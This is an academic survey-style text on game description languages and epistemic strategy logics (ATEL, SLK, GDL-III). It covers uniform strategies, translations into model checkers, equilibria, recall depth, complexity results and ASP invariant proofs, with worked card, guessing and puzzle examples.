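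*Strategic and Epistemic Reasoning for the Game Description Language GDL-II* (Ruan and Thielscher, 2012) uses a card game adapted from Jamroga and van der Hoek. In its three-card deck, the Ace beats the King, the King beats the Queen, and the Queen beats the Ace. The random player deals one card to Bob and one to itself, and leaves the third in the deck. Bob sees only his own card. He then keeps it or trades it for the one in the deck, and the better card wins.

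| Bob's card | Random's card | Keep | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace | King | wins | loses |
| Ace | Queen | loses | wins |
| King | Queen | wins | loses |
| King | Ace | loses | wins |
| Queen | Ace | wins | loses |
| Queen | King | loses | wins |

After every deal exactly one of Bob's moves wins. If he holds the Ace, he can work this out, so he knows that he has a winning move. But he has to keep against the King and trade against the Queen, and he can't tell these two positions apart.

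A strategy is *uniform* if it chooses the same move after any two histories that look alike to the player. Of the 64 functions from the six positions to Bob's two moves, one always wins. Eight are uniform, since a uniform strategy depends only on Bob's card, and each of these eight wins after exactly three of the six deals.

Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's alternating-time temporal epistemic logic (ATEL) adds the operators K and C to ATL. In its original form, ATEL accepts any function from states to moves as a strategy. Jamroga and Ågotnes, in *Constructive Knowledge*, object to this with the example of a robber who doesn't know the code of a safe. The rule "type 00000 if the code is 00000, type 00001 if it is 00001, and so on" counts as a strategy, so in ATEL the robber can open the safe and knows this.

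Requiring uniform strategies doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the banker has set the code to 23087. Typing 23087 whatever happens is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind works, but doesn't know which.

The ATEL of Ruan and Thielscher has this remaining fault. They admit only uniform strategies, but test them only on plays that start from the actual state. If Bob has the Ace against a King, "always keep" passes the test. If he has it against a Queen, "always trade" does. The formula ⟨⟨bob⟩⟩◇win is therefore true in both positions, and so is K_bob⟨⟨bob⟩⟩◇win. Three different conditions can stand behind "Bob can force a win":

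| Condition | Before the deal | Holding the Ace |
|---|---|---|
| some function from states to moves wins (original ATEL) | true | true |
| some uniform strategy wins from the actual state (Ruan and Thielscher) | false | true |
| one uniform strategy wins from every state that looks like the actual one | false | false |

Only the last condition describes a plan that Bob can carry out. Under the version that tests only the actual state, Bob cannot force a win before the deal but supposedly can after every deal. Building up a guarantee move by move, as in the recursion principle of GDR, works for games where players see everything but would give the wrong answer here.

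Jamroga and Ågotnes introduce an operator for the strictest condition, which they call constructive knowledge. Players constructively know that they can achieve φ if they could present one strategy that achieves it from every state they consider possible. Jamroga and Ågotnes define this by evaluating formulas at sets of states instead of single states, and checking a formula takes no more computation than in most earlier proposals. Knowledge is harder to define for groups. A gang of robbers who can talk beforehand may pool what they know to find a strategy. If they can't talk, each of them has to identify the same strategy alone and know that the others will identify it too. Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of group knowledge fits all cases.

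Knowing another player's strategy can also change what a player knows about the game. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes each player's strategy part of the state, so formulas can express what a player would know if they knew some of the other players' strategies.

### Translating GDL-II into ATEL

Ruan and Thielscher connect GDL-II to ATEL in two ways. They build a model from the rules, and they rewrite the rules as one long ATEL formula.

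The model is a tree of histories, with a link for each player between any two histories that look alike to that player. It has to be a tree because different histories can end in the same position. For example, Bob can hold the Ace against a King because he kept it or because he traded a Queen for it, and he knows which he did. The card game has twelve complete histories but only six final positions.

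Ruan and Thielscher leave `random` out of the list of players, although the next state depends on its move. The definition works if one keeps `random` as a player that never joins a coalition. A guarantee must then hold against every random choice, however improbable. In the Monty Hall game, a candidate picks one of three doors, the host opens another that doesn't hide the prize, and the candidate may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins with probability 2/3 and staying with probability 1/3, but in ATEL neither strategy guarantees a win.

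The formula follows Ruan's earlier translation of GDL into ATL, with facts that record the previous state and the moves just made. Ruan and Thielscher no longer need the extra state after the end of the game, because they evaluate formulas on finite plays. They also add formulas that rule out the unwanted solutions that completion allows when facts depend on each other in a circle. The new part deals with `sees`. For each player i and each thing x that i might see, let B be the condition under which the rules let i see x, evaluated one step earlier:

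```
Kᵢ sees(i,x)_old  ↔  B
Kᵢ ¬sees(i,x)_old ↔  ¬B
```

So players always know what they have just seen and what they have not. Another part states that they know their own moves.

Ruan and Thielscher then claim that an ATEL formula is true in the game's model exactly if it follows from the translated rules. Every formula that follows from the rules is true in the model, but some true formulas don't follow, because the translation sets a minimum on what players know and no maximum. If Bob could see both cards in the card game, he would still know his own moves and percepts, so every part of the translation would remain true, but he could tell the King from the Queen and always win. One therefore can't prove from the translated rules that a player is unaware of some true fact, or that Bob has no winning strategy before the deal. The published proof shows that states that look alike in any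 model of the translated rules also look alike in the game, but it doesn't show the converse. Checking a formula directly on the game's model avoids the problem.

In general, no algorithm can check ATL formulas for players who have perfect memory but see only part of the state. Ruan and Thielscher avoid this problem by relying on the fact that every match in a competition must end, which leaves only finitely many histories and strategies, so a program can try them all. The program they sketch would stop searching after the first strategy that fails, because it never resets the variable that records the failure, but this is easy to correct.

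The check still takes an enormous amount of computation. In Private-PEEK, a relative of the game PEEK-G4 with private information, deciding who can win is complete for doubly exponential time. The ATEL check is at least this hard, and Ruan and Thielscher leave open how much harder it might be. They report no implementation.

### What a player ought to know

In GDL, every player can work out their legal moves and notice the end of the game. In GDL-II a designer has to check this, because a player who doesn't know the legal moves might submit an illegal one through no fault of their own. Ruan and Thielscher give these formulas:

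| Requirement | ATEL formula |
|---|---|
| players know that their legal moves are legal | ⟨⟨⟩⟩□ ⋀ (legal(i,m) → Kᵢ legal(i,m)) |
| once the game is over, this is common knowledge | ⟨⟨⟩⟩□ (terminal → C terminal) |
| a player who has a winning strategy knows this | ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇winᵢ → Kᵢ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇winᵢ |

Krieg-Tictactoe's rule about failed attempts exists to meet the first requirement. If players could legally mark only blank cells, they would not know which moves they could make, so the rules make attempts on the opponent's cells legal and reject them afterwards.

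The third formula is true throughout the card game, where it does Bob no good. Ruan and Thielscher know that it doesn't identify a strategy, and they suggest how a player might find a move. If i knows that i has a winning strategy, i should look for a move m that passes the following test in every state that looks like the current one:

⟨⟨i⟩⟩○(done(i,m) ∧ ⟨⟨i⟩⟩◇winᵢ).

Suppose Bob had to wait one step between seeing his card and choosing. Waiting would pass this test, since he could still "force a win" afterwards, but on the next step neither keeping nor trading would pass. So the test is reliable for a move that ends the game, but an earlier move that passes it may leave the player stuck. A safe test would have to require a single strategy that wins from every position the player will consider possible after the move.

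### Knowledge inside the rules of a logic

*Epistemic GDL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) adds the knowledge operators to GDL itself and leaves out coalitions. Its formulas can express the rules of a game in which players see only part of the state, and what players know about the game and about each other's knowledge. For instance, the same language can express the rule that makes action a legal and the condition legal(a) → Kᵢ legal(a), which means that player i knows a is legal whenever it is.

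Checking an Epistemic GDL formula is in the class Δ₂ᵖ, which contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NP problems. It is at least as hard as the problems in Θ₂ᵖ, for which the program may call the solver only a logarithmic number of times. Both classes belong to the polynomial hierarchy and are far below doubly exponential time. Much of the difference from ATEL must come from never having to search for a strategy when checking an Epistemic GDL formula. In exchange, the logic cannot express what a player can force. A variant has had a sound and complete proof system since 2017.

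A knowledge operator is also useful for writing strategies as formulas that recommend moves. In the card game, the rule ○win, "after this move Bob has won", recommends keeping the Ace against a King and trading it against a Queen, so it isn't uniform. If K_bob ranges over the positions that look alike to Bob and holds his move fixed, then K_bob○win recommends a move only if that move wins in all of these positions. Any rule that begins with K_bob recommends the same moves in positions that look alike to Bob, so it is uniform.

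The rule K_bob○win is not complete, and in the card game it selects no move. Zhang and Thielscher's prioritised disjunction can supply a fallback, as in K_bob○win ▽ "keep". If each rule selects the same moves in positions Bob cannot tell apart, so does the combination.

### Checking games with MCK

In *Model Checking for Reasoning about Incomplete Information Games* (2013), Huang, Ruan and Thielscher leave out strategies to get a working tool. They translate GDL-II into the input language of MCK ("Model Checking Knowledge"), an existing model checker for formulas about time and knowledge. Unlike the translator for MOCHA, this one comes with a proof that a formula is true of the translated game exactly if it is true of the original.

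They ran it on four games from a public collection, using a 3.3 GHz machine with 8 GB of memory:

| Property | Monty Hall | Krieg-Tictactoe | Transit | Meier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every match ends | 0.5 s | 31 min | 12 s | 6 s |
| players have a legal move until the end | 0.5 s | 59 min | 8 s | 10 s |
| each player wins some match | 0.7 s | 5 min | 11 s | 17 s |
| players know when the game is over | 0.6 s | 6 h 21 min | 15 s | 7 s |
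| players know whether each move is legal | 0.6 s | 6 h 17 min | 14 s | 23 s |
| players know their scores at the end | 0.4 s | 1 h 32 min | 45 s | 11 s |

The check of Meier, a dice game, showed that its matches don't always end, so the published description breaks one of the competition's basic requirements.

The checking times depend heavily on the encoding. If exactly one of several facts is true in every state, as with `step(1)`, `step(2)` and `step(3)`, a single variable with several values can replace them. For Meier, this reduced 126 yes/no variables to four variables with about as many combinations of values as 22 yes/no variables. With only part of this merging, the check that every match ends took more than two hours instead of six seconds, and the three checks about knowledge gave no result within ten hours.

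Huang and colleagues still found tic-tac-toe with hidden marks difficult. They also wrote a more abstract version by hand for MCK, which suggested that MCK can handle the number of states and that the translation is the bottleneck. None of the six properties concerns what one player can force, since "each player wins some match" is only weak winnability.

### Games whose rules depend on knowledge

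In GDL-II, players have knowledge, but the rules can't refer to it, so the language can't describe games where the aim is to learn or hide something. In the Russian Cards problem, for example, two players try to tell each other their hands through public announcements without a third player learning any card.

Thielscher, in *GDL-III* (2017), adds one more keyword. `knows(R,P)` is true if player R knows P, and `knows(P)` is true if P is common knowledge. One of the examples is the Muddy Children puzzle, in which at least one child has mud on their forehead and each child sees only the others' foreheads. Two rules make the children honest:

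```
legal(C, say(yes)) :- knows(C, isMuddy(C)).
legal(C, say(no))  :- role(C), distinct(C,random), not knows(C, isMuddy(C)).
```

Suppose there are two children, Ann and Bob. The random player distributes the mud in round 1. In round 2 neither child has seen anything yet, so both say no, and then they see each other's foreheads. If only Bob is muddy, he sees that Ann is clean and has to say yes in round 3. If both are muddy, both say no again. Ann then reasons that Bob would have said yes if her forehead were clean, and Bob reasons likewise, so both now know they are muddy. In general, if n children are muddy, they find out after n + 1 rounds. The rules specify only what the children see, hear and may say, not how they reason.

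In GDL-II, one can work out the tree of histories first and then what players know. In GDL-III this is impossible because the legal moves depend on what players know, which in turn depends on which histories are possible. Thielscher therefore defines histories and knowledge together, one round at a time. To avoid circular definitions, a fact must not depend on whether anyone knows it.

No algorithm can decide for every GDL-III game whether it always ends, even if the games have finitely many states. Thielscher proves this by letting a game simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer with an unlimited tape. Each cell of the tape is a history that the players consider possible. The histories form a chain in which Ann cannot tell the first from the second, Bob cannot tell the second from the third, and so on, alternating between the two players. Each player's beliefs about what the other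 considers possible can therefore keep getting more deeply nested while the number of states stays fixed. The game ends when it is no longer common knowledge that the machine is still running. A designer can guarantee that a game ends by adding a step counter, as chess descriptions do.

The rules can also solve puzzles without anyone playing to win. In the puzzle known as Cheryl's Birthday, Cheryl lists ten dates and privately tells Albert the month and Bernard the day:

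| Month | Days |
|---|---|
| May | 15, 16, 19 |
| June | 17, 18 |
| July | 14, 16 |
| August | 14, 15, 17 |

Albert says that he doesn't know the date and knows that Bernard doesn't either. Bernard says that he now knows it, and then Albert says that he does too. In GDL-III each announcement is legal only if it is true, so the legal plays are exactly the solutions. Albert's first statement rules out May and June, because the 19th occurs only in May and the 18th only in June, and Bernard would have known the date from either. Bernard's statement rules out the 14th, which leaves 16 July and two dates in August. Albert can be sure only if the month is July, so the date is 16 July. Thielscher tested larger random versions with an answer set solver. With 10,000 dates, a run took 3.8 seconds on average.

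Thielscher also suggests that a player of an ordinary GDL-II game could use `knows` to write strategies that depend on what the players know. Programs with such strategies have since played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see every hand but their own, close to optimally.

### Observations or diagrams of uncertainty

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), the family that includes public announcement logic, can describe the same puzzles by representing an action as a diagram of the events that may be taking place. Each event has a precondition and an effect, and links show which events each player cannot tell apart. In GDL-III, these links follow instead from the `sees` rules in the game description.

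In *Game Description Language and Dynamic Epistemic Logic Compared* (2018, with a journal version in 2021), Engesser, Mattmüller and colleagues found that the simpler notation loses nothing for large parts of both languages. One can translate descriptions in either direction so that the same sequences of actions are legal and the same formulas about individual and common knowledge are true.

The translation from GDL-III doesn't allow circular definitions, and it assumes that only one player has a real choice at each step. Matching Pennies fits this assumption if one player chooses after the other without seeing the first coin. In the translation into GDL-III, the random player picks the starting situation and, after each action, the event that takes place. Each player sees a token for the group of events that look alike to them.

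GDL-III descriptions can be much shorter than ordinary DEL ones. Suppose player 1 flips a switch and, if a light is on, sees how the switch was set before. GDL-III needs two `sees` rules for what the player learns, one for each setting. Ordinary DEL needs four events, one for each combination of light and switch, and the number of events can grow exponentially with more facts and observations. Engesser and colleagues avoid this growth with a more compact diagram, which has only one event per action and links that carry conditions on what the player has observed.

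Neither language has an operator for what a player can force. Asking whether one strategy wins from every position that Bob considers possible, as in the card game, requires a logic with both knowledge and strategies. He and colleagues have connected GDL-II to such a logic.

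## Guaranteed payoffs and equilibria in strategy logic

He and colleagues connected GDL-II to epistemic strategy logic (SLK). SLK has variables that stand for whole strategies, so two parts of a formula can refer to the same strategy. SLK can therefore express a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating alone.

### Variables for strategies

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∃x φ | some strategy x makes φ true (usually printed ⟨⟨x⟩⟩φ) |
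| ∀x φ | every strategy x makes φ true |
| (i,x) φ | φ is true if player i follows x |
| Kᵢ φ | player i knows φ |
| ○φ, ◇φ, φ U ψ | next, eventually, until |

ATL's operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ both selects strategies and assigns them to players. In SLK, a quantifier selects a strategy and a separate binding (i,x) assigns it to player i. Once every player has a strategy, only one play is possible, so ◇φ means that φ comes true on that play.

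The variables range over uniform strategies. A formula may give one strategy to several players, as in ∃x (1,x)(2,x)φ, and x must then be uniform for both players 1 and 2.

Let `over` be true when the game has ended. Player 1 can secure a payoff of at least U in a two-player game if

∃x ∀y (1,x)(2,y) ◇( over ∧ some goal(1,p) with p ≥ U ),

where "some" is short for a finite disjunction. With more players, each opponent gets a ∀-variable. For U = 100 this is the forced win from the ATL playability conditions, now for players who see only part of the game. Swapping the quantifiers to ∀y ∃x gives only the weaker claim that held in Matching Pennies, that player 1 has a good answer to every plan of player 2.

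### Why ATL cannot express an equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium for two players looks like this, with best(2) defined like best(1):

```
equilibrium  =  ∃x ∃y (1,x)(2,y) ( best(1) ∧ best(2) )

best(1)      =  for some score g:
                  ◇( over ∧ goal(1,g) )
                  ∧ ∀z (1,z) ◇( over ∧ some goal(1,h) with h ≤ g )
```

The first line of best(1) fixes player 1's score g. In the second, (1,z) replaces player 1's strategy x with z while player 2 keeps y, so the formula covers every strategy player 1 could play against this y. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) likewise attributes the ability to express equilibria to using one strategy in several contexts.

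ATL cannot hold y fixed, because every ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ ranges over all possible replies afresh. Two versions of a small game show that this matters. In the first, player 2 shows heads or tails, and player 1 simultaneously shows heads, shows tails or folds. If player 1 folds, both score 0. Otherwise player 1 scores 100 if the coins match, and player 2 scores 100 if they don't. This game has no equilibrium. If player 1 folds, they would have done better by matching the coin. Otherwise, the loser would have done better by showing the other side.

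The second version gives player 1 an extra move, a safe bet. The safe bet earns 100 points for player 1 if player 2 shows tails, and both players score 0 if player 2 shows heads. Now "safe bet, tails" is an equilibrium, since player 1 can't score more than 100 and player 2 scores 0 whether they show heads or tails.

Yet every coalition can force the same things in both versions. The safe bet guarantees only that player 1 wins or nobody scores. Folding already guarantees that nobody scores, so the safe bet adds nothing to what player 1 can force. Either of player 2's coins may lead to any of the three results, with or without the safe bet. Together, the players can bring about each result in both versions. Every ATL formula about the scores therefore has the same truth value in both, so none can mean "an equilibrium exists". A formula that also named the moves could express this by covering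 every pair of moves, but it would work only for this game.

Strategies in SLK are deterministic, so the equilibrium formula is false in Matching Pennies, although Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. The logic also has no probabilities, so He and colleagues treat `random` as a player who sees everything and follows a fixed plan. A formula that puts ∃ in front of this player's strategy, as the equilibrium formula does, needs only one favourable plan to be true. The guarantee uses ∀ instead, so it must hold for every plan.

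### Rules that update all at once

To check such formulas, He and colleagues translate GDL-II into the input language of MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems. Its extension MCMAS-SLK handles SLK. The translation makes every fact of the game a variable of the environment. Each player can observe only their own legal moves, what the `sees` rules have shown them, and two bookkeeping variables.

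The difficulty is timing. MCMAS updates all variables at once, and a variable's new value may depend only on old values. Take the rules `a :- true(f)` and `terminal :- a`, and suppose that f has just become true:

| | true(f) | a | terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| f becomes true | yes | no | no |
| one step later | yes | yes | no |
| two steps later | yes | yes | yes |

In GDL-II the game ends as soon as `f` is true, but in the model `terminal` is wrong for two steps. MOCHA avoided this by updating `a` before `terminal` within a single step.

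He and colleagues wait until the values settle. Let δ be the length of the longest chain of facts in which each depends on the one before, here 2. After δ updates every derived fact is correct, whatever its value at the start, because a fact at the end of a chain of length d is correct after d updates. One move of the game then takes 2δ + 2 steps:

1. The players choose their moves, and the system records them.
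2. For δ steps, the `next` and `sees` facts settle.
3. The system copies the `next` facts into the position and the `sees` facts into the players' memory, and erases the moves.
4. For δ steps, the facts about the new position settle, including `legal`, `goal` and `terminal`.

This puts 2δ + 1 dummy states between consecutive real states, which makes five in the two-rule example. A counter tracks the steps, and a yes/no variable tracks the half. In the dummy states, the players' only action is "none". To keep outdated values from affecting a formula's truth value, `over` requires `terminal` to be true in a real state.

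He and colleagues prove by induction that the translation is correct. Every real state of the model has the same facts and legal moves as the game state reached by the same moves, and each player cannot tell it apart from the same other states. The proof covers descriptions without variables or circular definitions. It also assumes that players remember nothing beyond what they currently observe, which is a severe restriction in a game with hidden information.

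### How much a player remembers

SLK model checking is undecidable if strategies may depend on the whole history, and PSPACE-complete if they depend only on the current state. He and colleagues therefore put the memory into the state:

A player with *recall depth* D remembers their own moves in the last D steps and what they saw in the last D + 1 steps.

At depth 0, a player knows only the latest percepts. For greater depths, the translation adds a variable for each remembered move and percept, and shifts them back one place after each move. If the depth D equals the length of the longest match, players remember everything, so bounded recall covers every game that must end. Remembering more makes the model larger, because two positions with the same facts become different states when a player remembers different moves.

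If the recall depth is too small, players may seem unable to guarantee a payoff because they have forgotten something they need, or seem able to guarantee one because their opponents have forgotten something. Suppose player 2 presses one of two buttons in each of two rounds, sees nothing in between, and can stop player 1 from winning only by pressing left and then right. At depth 0 player 2 cannot tell the rounds apart and must press the same button twice under any uniform strategy, so the formula for a guaranteed win by player 1 is true. At depth 1 player 2 can tell the rounds apart, and the formula is false.

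*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a variant of SLK that deals with the second error. Its formulas can give strategies to only some players and leave the rest free to do anything, as in ATL. In this variant, the guarantee in the button game fails at every recall depth.

### An equilibrium of 8 and a guarantee of 7

The first experiment of the 2024 paper uses a small game for two players, x and o. Player x moves left or right. Player o then moves left or right without seeing x's choice. If x went left, the game ends there. Otherwise x moves once more, without seeing what o did. These are the scores, with x's first:

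| x's plan | o goes left | o goes right |
|---|---|---|
| left | 7, 9 | 9, 7 |
| right, then left | 8, 8 | 5, 4 |
| right, then right | 4, 10 | 6, 6 |

MCMAS-SLK found the equilibrium in which x goes right and then left, o goes left, and both get 8. If x alone changed plans, x would get 7 or 4, and if o alone did, o would get 4. The checker also confirmed that x can guarantee 7 but not 8. Going left at once gives x at least 7, while trying for 8 could leave x with 5 if o goes right.

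The difference between 7 and 8 is what x gains by trusting o. Going right and then left is the better plan for x only if x expects o to go left. Player o has good reason to go left, since doing so guarantees o at least 8, but the equilibrium formula doesn't express the players' reasons. It only requires that neither player can gain by changing plans while the other keeps theirs.

The checks also showed a flaw in the game's description. After moving, o cannot tell whether the game is over, because this depends on x's hidden first move. The description therefore fails the requirement that players know when a match has ended. Players also don't always know their scores at the end. All seven checks, at recall depth 3, finished within a second on a laptop.

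### Guessing a number

In the second game, player o picks a hidden number from 1 to N. Player x guesses until it finds the number, learning after each guess whether it was too low, too high or right. A correct first guess earns 100 points, and each further guess lowers the score, so "x finds the number within i guesses" is a claim about a guaranteed payoff. With seven numbers, finding the number on the third guess earns 66 points.

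The equilibrium formula is useless here. It is true because, for example, o can pick 5 while x's strategy is to guess 5 at once, and o has no reason to deviate since o always scores 0. He and colleagues therefore tested only guarantees, at recall depth 0. That is enough memory for binary search, because with seven numbers x starts with 4, and the last guess and its answer always determine the next guess.

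These are the times for checking whether x can find the number within i guesses, in seconds:

| | i = 1 | i = 2 | i = 3 | i = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 5 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| N = 6 | 4.68 | 4.83 | 4.85 | 5.06 |
| N = 7 | 11.66 | 12.26 | 14.42 | 40.73 |
| N = 8 | 13.67 | 14.11 | 144.95 | out of memory |

For N from 5 to 7, the checker proved that three guesses are enough and two are not. This agrees with binary search, which can find any of 2ⁱ − 1 numbers in i guesses. Eight numbers need a fourth guess, and the checker ran out of memory on that case.

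Any programmer can see that the missing answer is "yes", but the checker has to find this out by searching x's strategies. With eight numbers, x can distinguish 15 situations, which are the start and every useful pair of a guess and its answer. A strategy picks one of eight guesses in each situation, so there are 8¹⁵, or about 35 trillion, strategies, compared with 97 billion for seven numbers. MCMAS-SLK handles many strategies together, but its memory use still grows quickly.

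### What the check costs

Yifan He, in *Automatically Verifying and Repairing General Game Descriptions*, calls scalability the main limitation of this work. The PSPACE result doesn't explain it, because it assumes that the input lists every state. The complexity paper of 2026 gives the cost when the input is a compact description, such as MCMAS and similar tools use:

| Logic, for uniform strategies without memory | Input lists every state | Compact input |
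|---|---|---|
| SLK | PSPACE | AEXP(poly) |
| ATL | Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |
| ATL with ○ only, tested from the actual state | P | PSPACE |
| ATL with ○ only, tested from all states that look alike | between NP and Δ₂ᵖ | P^NEXP |

AEXP(poly) contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time if it may switch a polynomial number of times between guessing one good choice and checking all choices. P^NEXP contains those solvable in polynomial time with calls to a solver for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Each of the four problems is complete for the class listed in the last column. The entries for ATL correct an earlier classification as NEXP-complete.

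The proof for SLK by He and colleagues shows that the complexity comes from strategies acting as Boolean functions. If a player sees n switches, a memoryless strategy is a table with 2ⁿ lines, one for each setting of the switches, which is a Boolean function of n variables. The proof starts from formulas of the form "there is a function f such that for every function g …". Deciding these is already known to be complete for AEXP(poly). Each function becomes a player who sees exactly that function's arguments, and the function quantifiers become strategy quantifiers. The resulting SLK formulas are as hard as the original ones, even without K and U.

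Yifan He's earlier summary gives the complexity for GDL-II as EXPSPACE-complete. AEXP(poly) is contained in EXPSPACE, and the two are not known to be equal. The new result is for an abstract notation of Boolean formulas, but translating a variable-free GDL-II game into that notation makes it only polynomially longer, so the AEXP(poly) upper bound should apply to such games too.

The last two rows of the table return to the card game in which Bob had a winning move but couldn't identify it. Testing a strategy only from the actual state takes little computation when the formula concerns only the next step, because only the moves in that state matter. The stricter test, from every state that looks like the actual one, takes much more computation for a group. States that one member can't tell apart may look different to another, whose strategy then needs a separate move for each. For a single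 player like Bob the difference is small, because the same move has to work in all these states.

### Public moves and ordered information

Belardinelli's *Multi-valued Logics and Abstractions for the Verification of Strategic Properties in MAS* lists two kinds of restriction that can make hidden information manageable even for players with full memory. He and colleagues name both as extensions for their translation.

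One condition is that all moves are public. Poker meets it once the cards are dealt, since the players hide their cards but not their bets. Two histories that look alike to a player can then differ only in the deal. If k deals are possible, the player only has to remember the state the game would be in under each one, however long the match lasts. Krieg-Tictactoe violates the condition because players cannot see each other's marks.

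The other restriction is hierarchical information. As *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) defines it, the players can be ordered so that each observes at least as much as everyone before them. Number guessing meets this condition because o knows everything x knows, but poker doesn't because each player has cards the other can't see.

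The order helps because it stops beliefs about beliefs from nesting ever deeper. The undecidability proof for GDL-III relied on a chain of histories in which neighbours looked alike alternately to Ann and to Bob. If Bob sees everything Ann sees, then whatever looks alike to Bob also looks alike to Ann, so Ann can't tell any of the histories in the chain apart. It is then decidable whether a group of players can win. *Prophecies all the Way* (2025) adds that if they can win, they can do so with finite memory.

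The order of the quantifiers also matters in strategy logic. Berthon, Maubert and colleagues (2018) proved in *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* that model checking is decidable if strategies quantified deeper in the formula belong to players who observe more. In number guessing, "x has a strategy that works against every strategy of o" meets this condition, since x's strategy comes first and o observes more than x.

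Both restrictions are of limited use in general game playing. They remove the undecidability that comes with unlimited memory, but GDL-II games must end, so a large enough recall depth already removes it. They could still help with long matches, where remembering every step would make the model enormous. Even when players see everything, checking strategy logic with full memory is decidable but can need more space than any fixed tower of exponentials.

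### Short lists of rules

The third approach limits the strategies themselves. Jamroga, Malvone and Murano introduced *natural strategies* in 2017, with a journal version in 2019, as a model of plans that people can remember and carry out. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2025), in *When Natural Strategies Meet Fuzziness and Resource-Bounded Actions (Extended Version)*, restate the definition:

A natural strategy is an ordered list of condition-action pairs. The player performs the action of the first pair whose condition holds. The last condition is always true, so the player always has a move. The strategy's complexity is the total number of symbols in its conditions.

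Binary search on the numbers from 1 to 7 is such a list:

```
last guess 4 and too low   →  6
last guess 4               →  2
last guess 6 and too low   →  7
last guess 6               →  5
last guess 2 and too low   →  3
last guess 2               →  1
otherwise                  →  4
```

If "last guess 4" and "too low" count as one symbol each, like "and" and "otherwise", the complexity is 13. The order of the rules matters because the second applies only when 4 was too high. The list is a prioritised disjunction, in Zhang and Thielscher's sense, of rules that each recommend a single action. A list whose conditions mention only what the player observes is always uniform.

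In a version with recall, the conditions are regular expressions that describe the history so far. For example, a condition can be "a cross at some point, then only dots", even if nothing in the current position records this.

NatATL is ATL with a bound on this complexity, so ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ with a bound k means that the members of C have natural strategies of total complexity at most k that achieve the goal. Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, list the known costs of checking it, for models that list every state:

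| Strategies | k fixed | k part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| without memory | P | Δ₂ᵖ-complete |
| with recall | in Δ₂ᵖ | in PSPACE |

The problem stays decidable even with recall. But "P" is misleading, because the polynomial includes a factor for the number of lists to try, which grows exponentially with k. Many of these lists describe the same strategy. Bounding complexity helps little in binary search, where k has to grow with N because the list needs a separate rule for almost every number. It helps in games where a few general conditions cover most positions.

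The 2025 paper adds costs and degrees of truth. Each action uses up part of a fixed budget, and a goal such as keeping a safe distance can be partly met. In its example, a drone and the person it guides must reach safety without a pursuer getting too close, using rules of complexity at most 2 and an energy budget of 5. Checking for memoryless strategies still takes polynomial time when both bounds are fixed, and is again Δ₂ᵖ-complete when they are part of the input.

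Exhaustive search over lists of rules quickly becomes impractical. According to the 2026 paper, an existing tool called NatSTV took 0.8 seconds on a model with 6 states and about 312 seconds on one with 12, and it timed out at 14. Aruta and colleagues instead have a language model, Qwen3-32B, propose a list. The model checker VITAMIN accepts the list only if it achieves the goal within the bound. If the list fails, the language model gets an explanation and tries again. The process took about 200 seconds on a model with 50 states, a coalition of 11 players and k = 100.

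The pipeline was right in 92% of 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases VITAMIN rejected the proposed strategy, and in 72 the language model proposed nothing although a winning strategy existed in plain ATL. Some of the 72 may not be errors, because the winning strategy may need more than k symbols. The comparison with NatSTV is also uneven, because NatSTV can prove that no short list works, while the new pipeline can prove this only when no strategy of any length works. A list that VITAMIN accepts is a proved guarantee, but failing to find one usually doesn't show that none exists.

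## Proving invariants and solving games with logic solvers

General-purpose solvers avoid the expansion of the whole state space that limits ATL model checkers to very small games. They take a set of logical constraints and search for values that satisfy them, without listing the states one by one. GDL rules already form a logic program, so a translation into answer set programming (ASP) mostly has to add a time stamp to every fact that can change:

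```
next(control(oplayer)) :- true(control(xplayer)).            in GDL
true(control(oplayer),T+1) :- true(control(xplayer),T).      in ASP
```

The kind of solver and the difficulty of its task depend on the guarantee that one wants:

| Question about the next n steps | Quantifiers over moves | Solver | Complexity for rules without variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does φ hold whatever the players do? | ∀ | ASP | co-NP |
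| Can a player with no opponent reach a win? | ∃ | ASP | NP |
| Can one player force a win against another? | ∃∀∃∀… | quantified Boolean formulas | PSPACE |

In co-NP, every false claim has a short refutation, which here is a single line of play.

### Properties that hold in every play

An invariant is a property of every state that play can reach. For example, if no cell ever has two contents, `cell(X,Y,Piece)` probably describes a board, and a program can build a heuristic on that. Schiffel and Thielscher proved such properties by induction in *Automated Theorem Proving for General Game Playing*, instead of guessing them from random matches. Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher (2012) extended the method to properties of several successive states in *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing*.

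Their formulas combine GDL's predicates with the usual connectives, the operator ○ ("in the next state") and quantifiers that count, such as "for at most one X". They contain no strategies. The operator ○ is needed to express "a cross in the corner stays there" but not "exactly one player has the turn".

A proof has two halves, and each is an answer set program that searches for a counterexample. The base case asks whether the property fails in the initial state. The induction step asks whether some legal move leads from a state with the property to a state without it. If neither program has an answer set, the property holds in every reachable state. For "exactly one player has the turn" in tic-tac-toe, the induction step consists of the time-stamped rules and these lines:

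```
0 { true(F,0) : fact(F) }.                     % any set of facts may hold now
:- terminal(0).                                % the game is not over
1 { does(P,M,0) : move(P,M) } 1 :- role(P).    % every player makes one move
:- does(P,M,0), not legal(P,M,0).              % and the move is legal

one(T) :- 1 { true(control(xplayer),T); true(control(oplayer),T) } 1, time(T).
:- not one(0).                                 % the property holds now
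:- one(1).                                     % discard plays where it still holds
```

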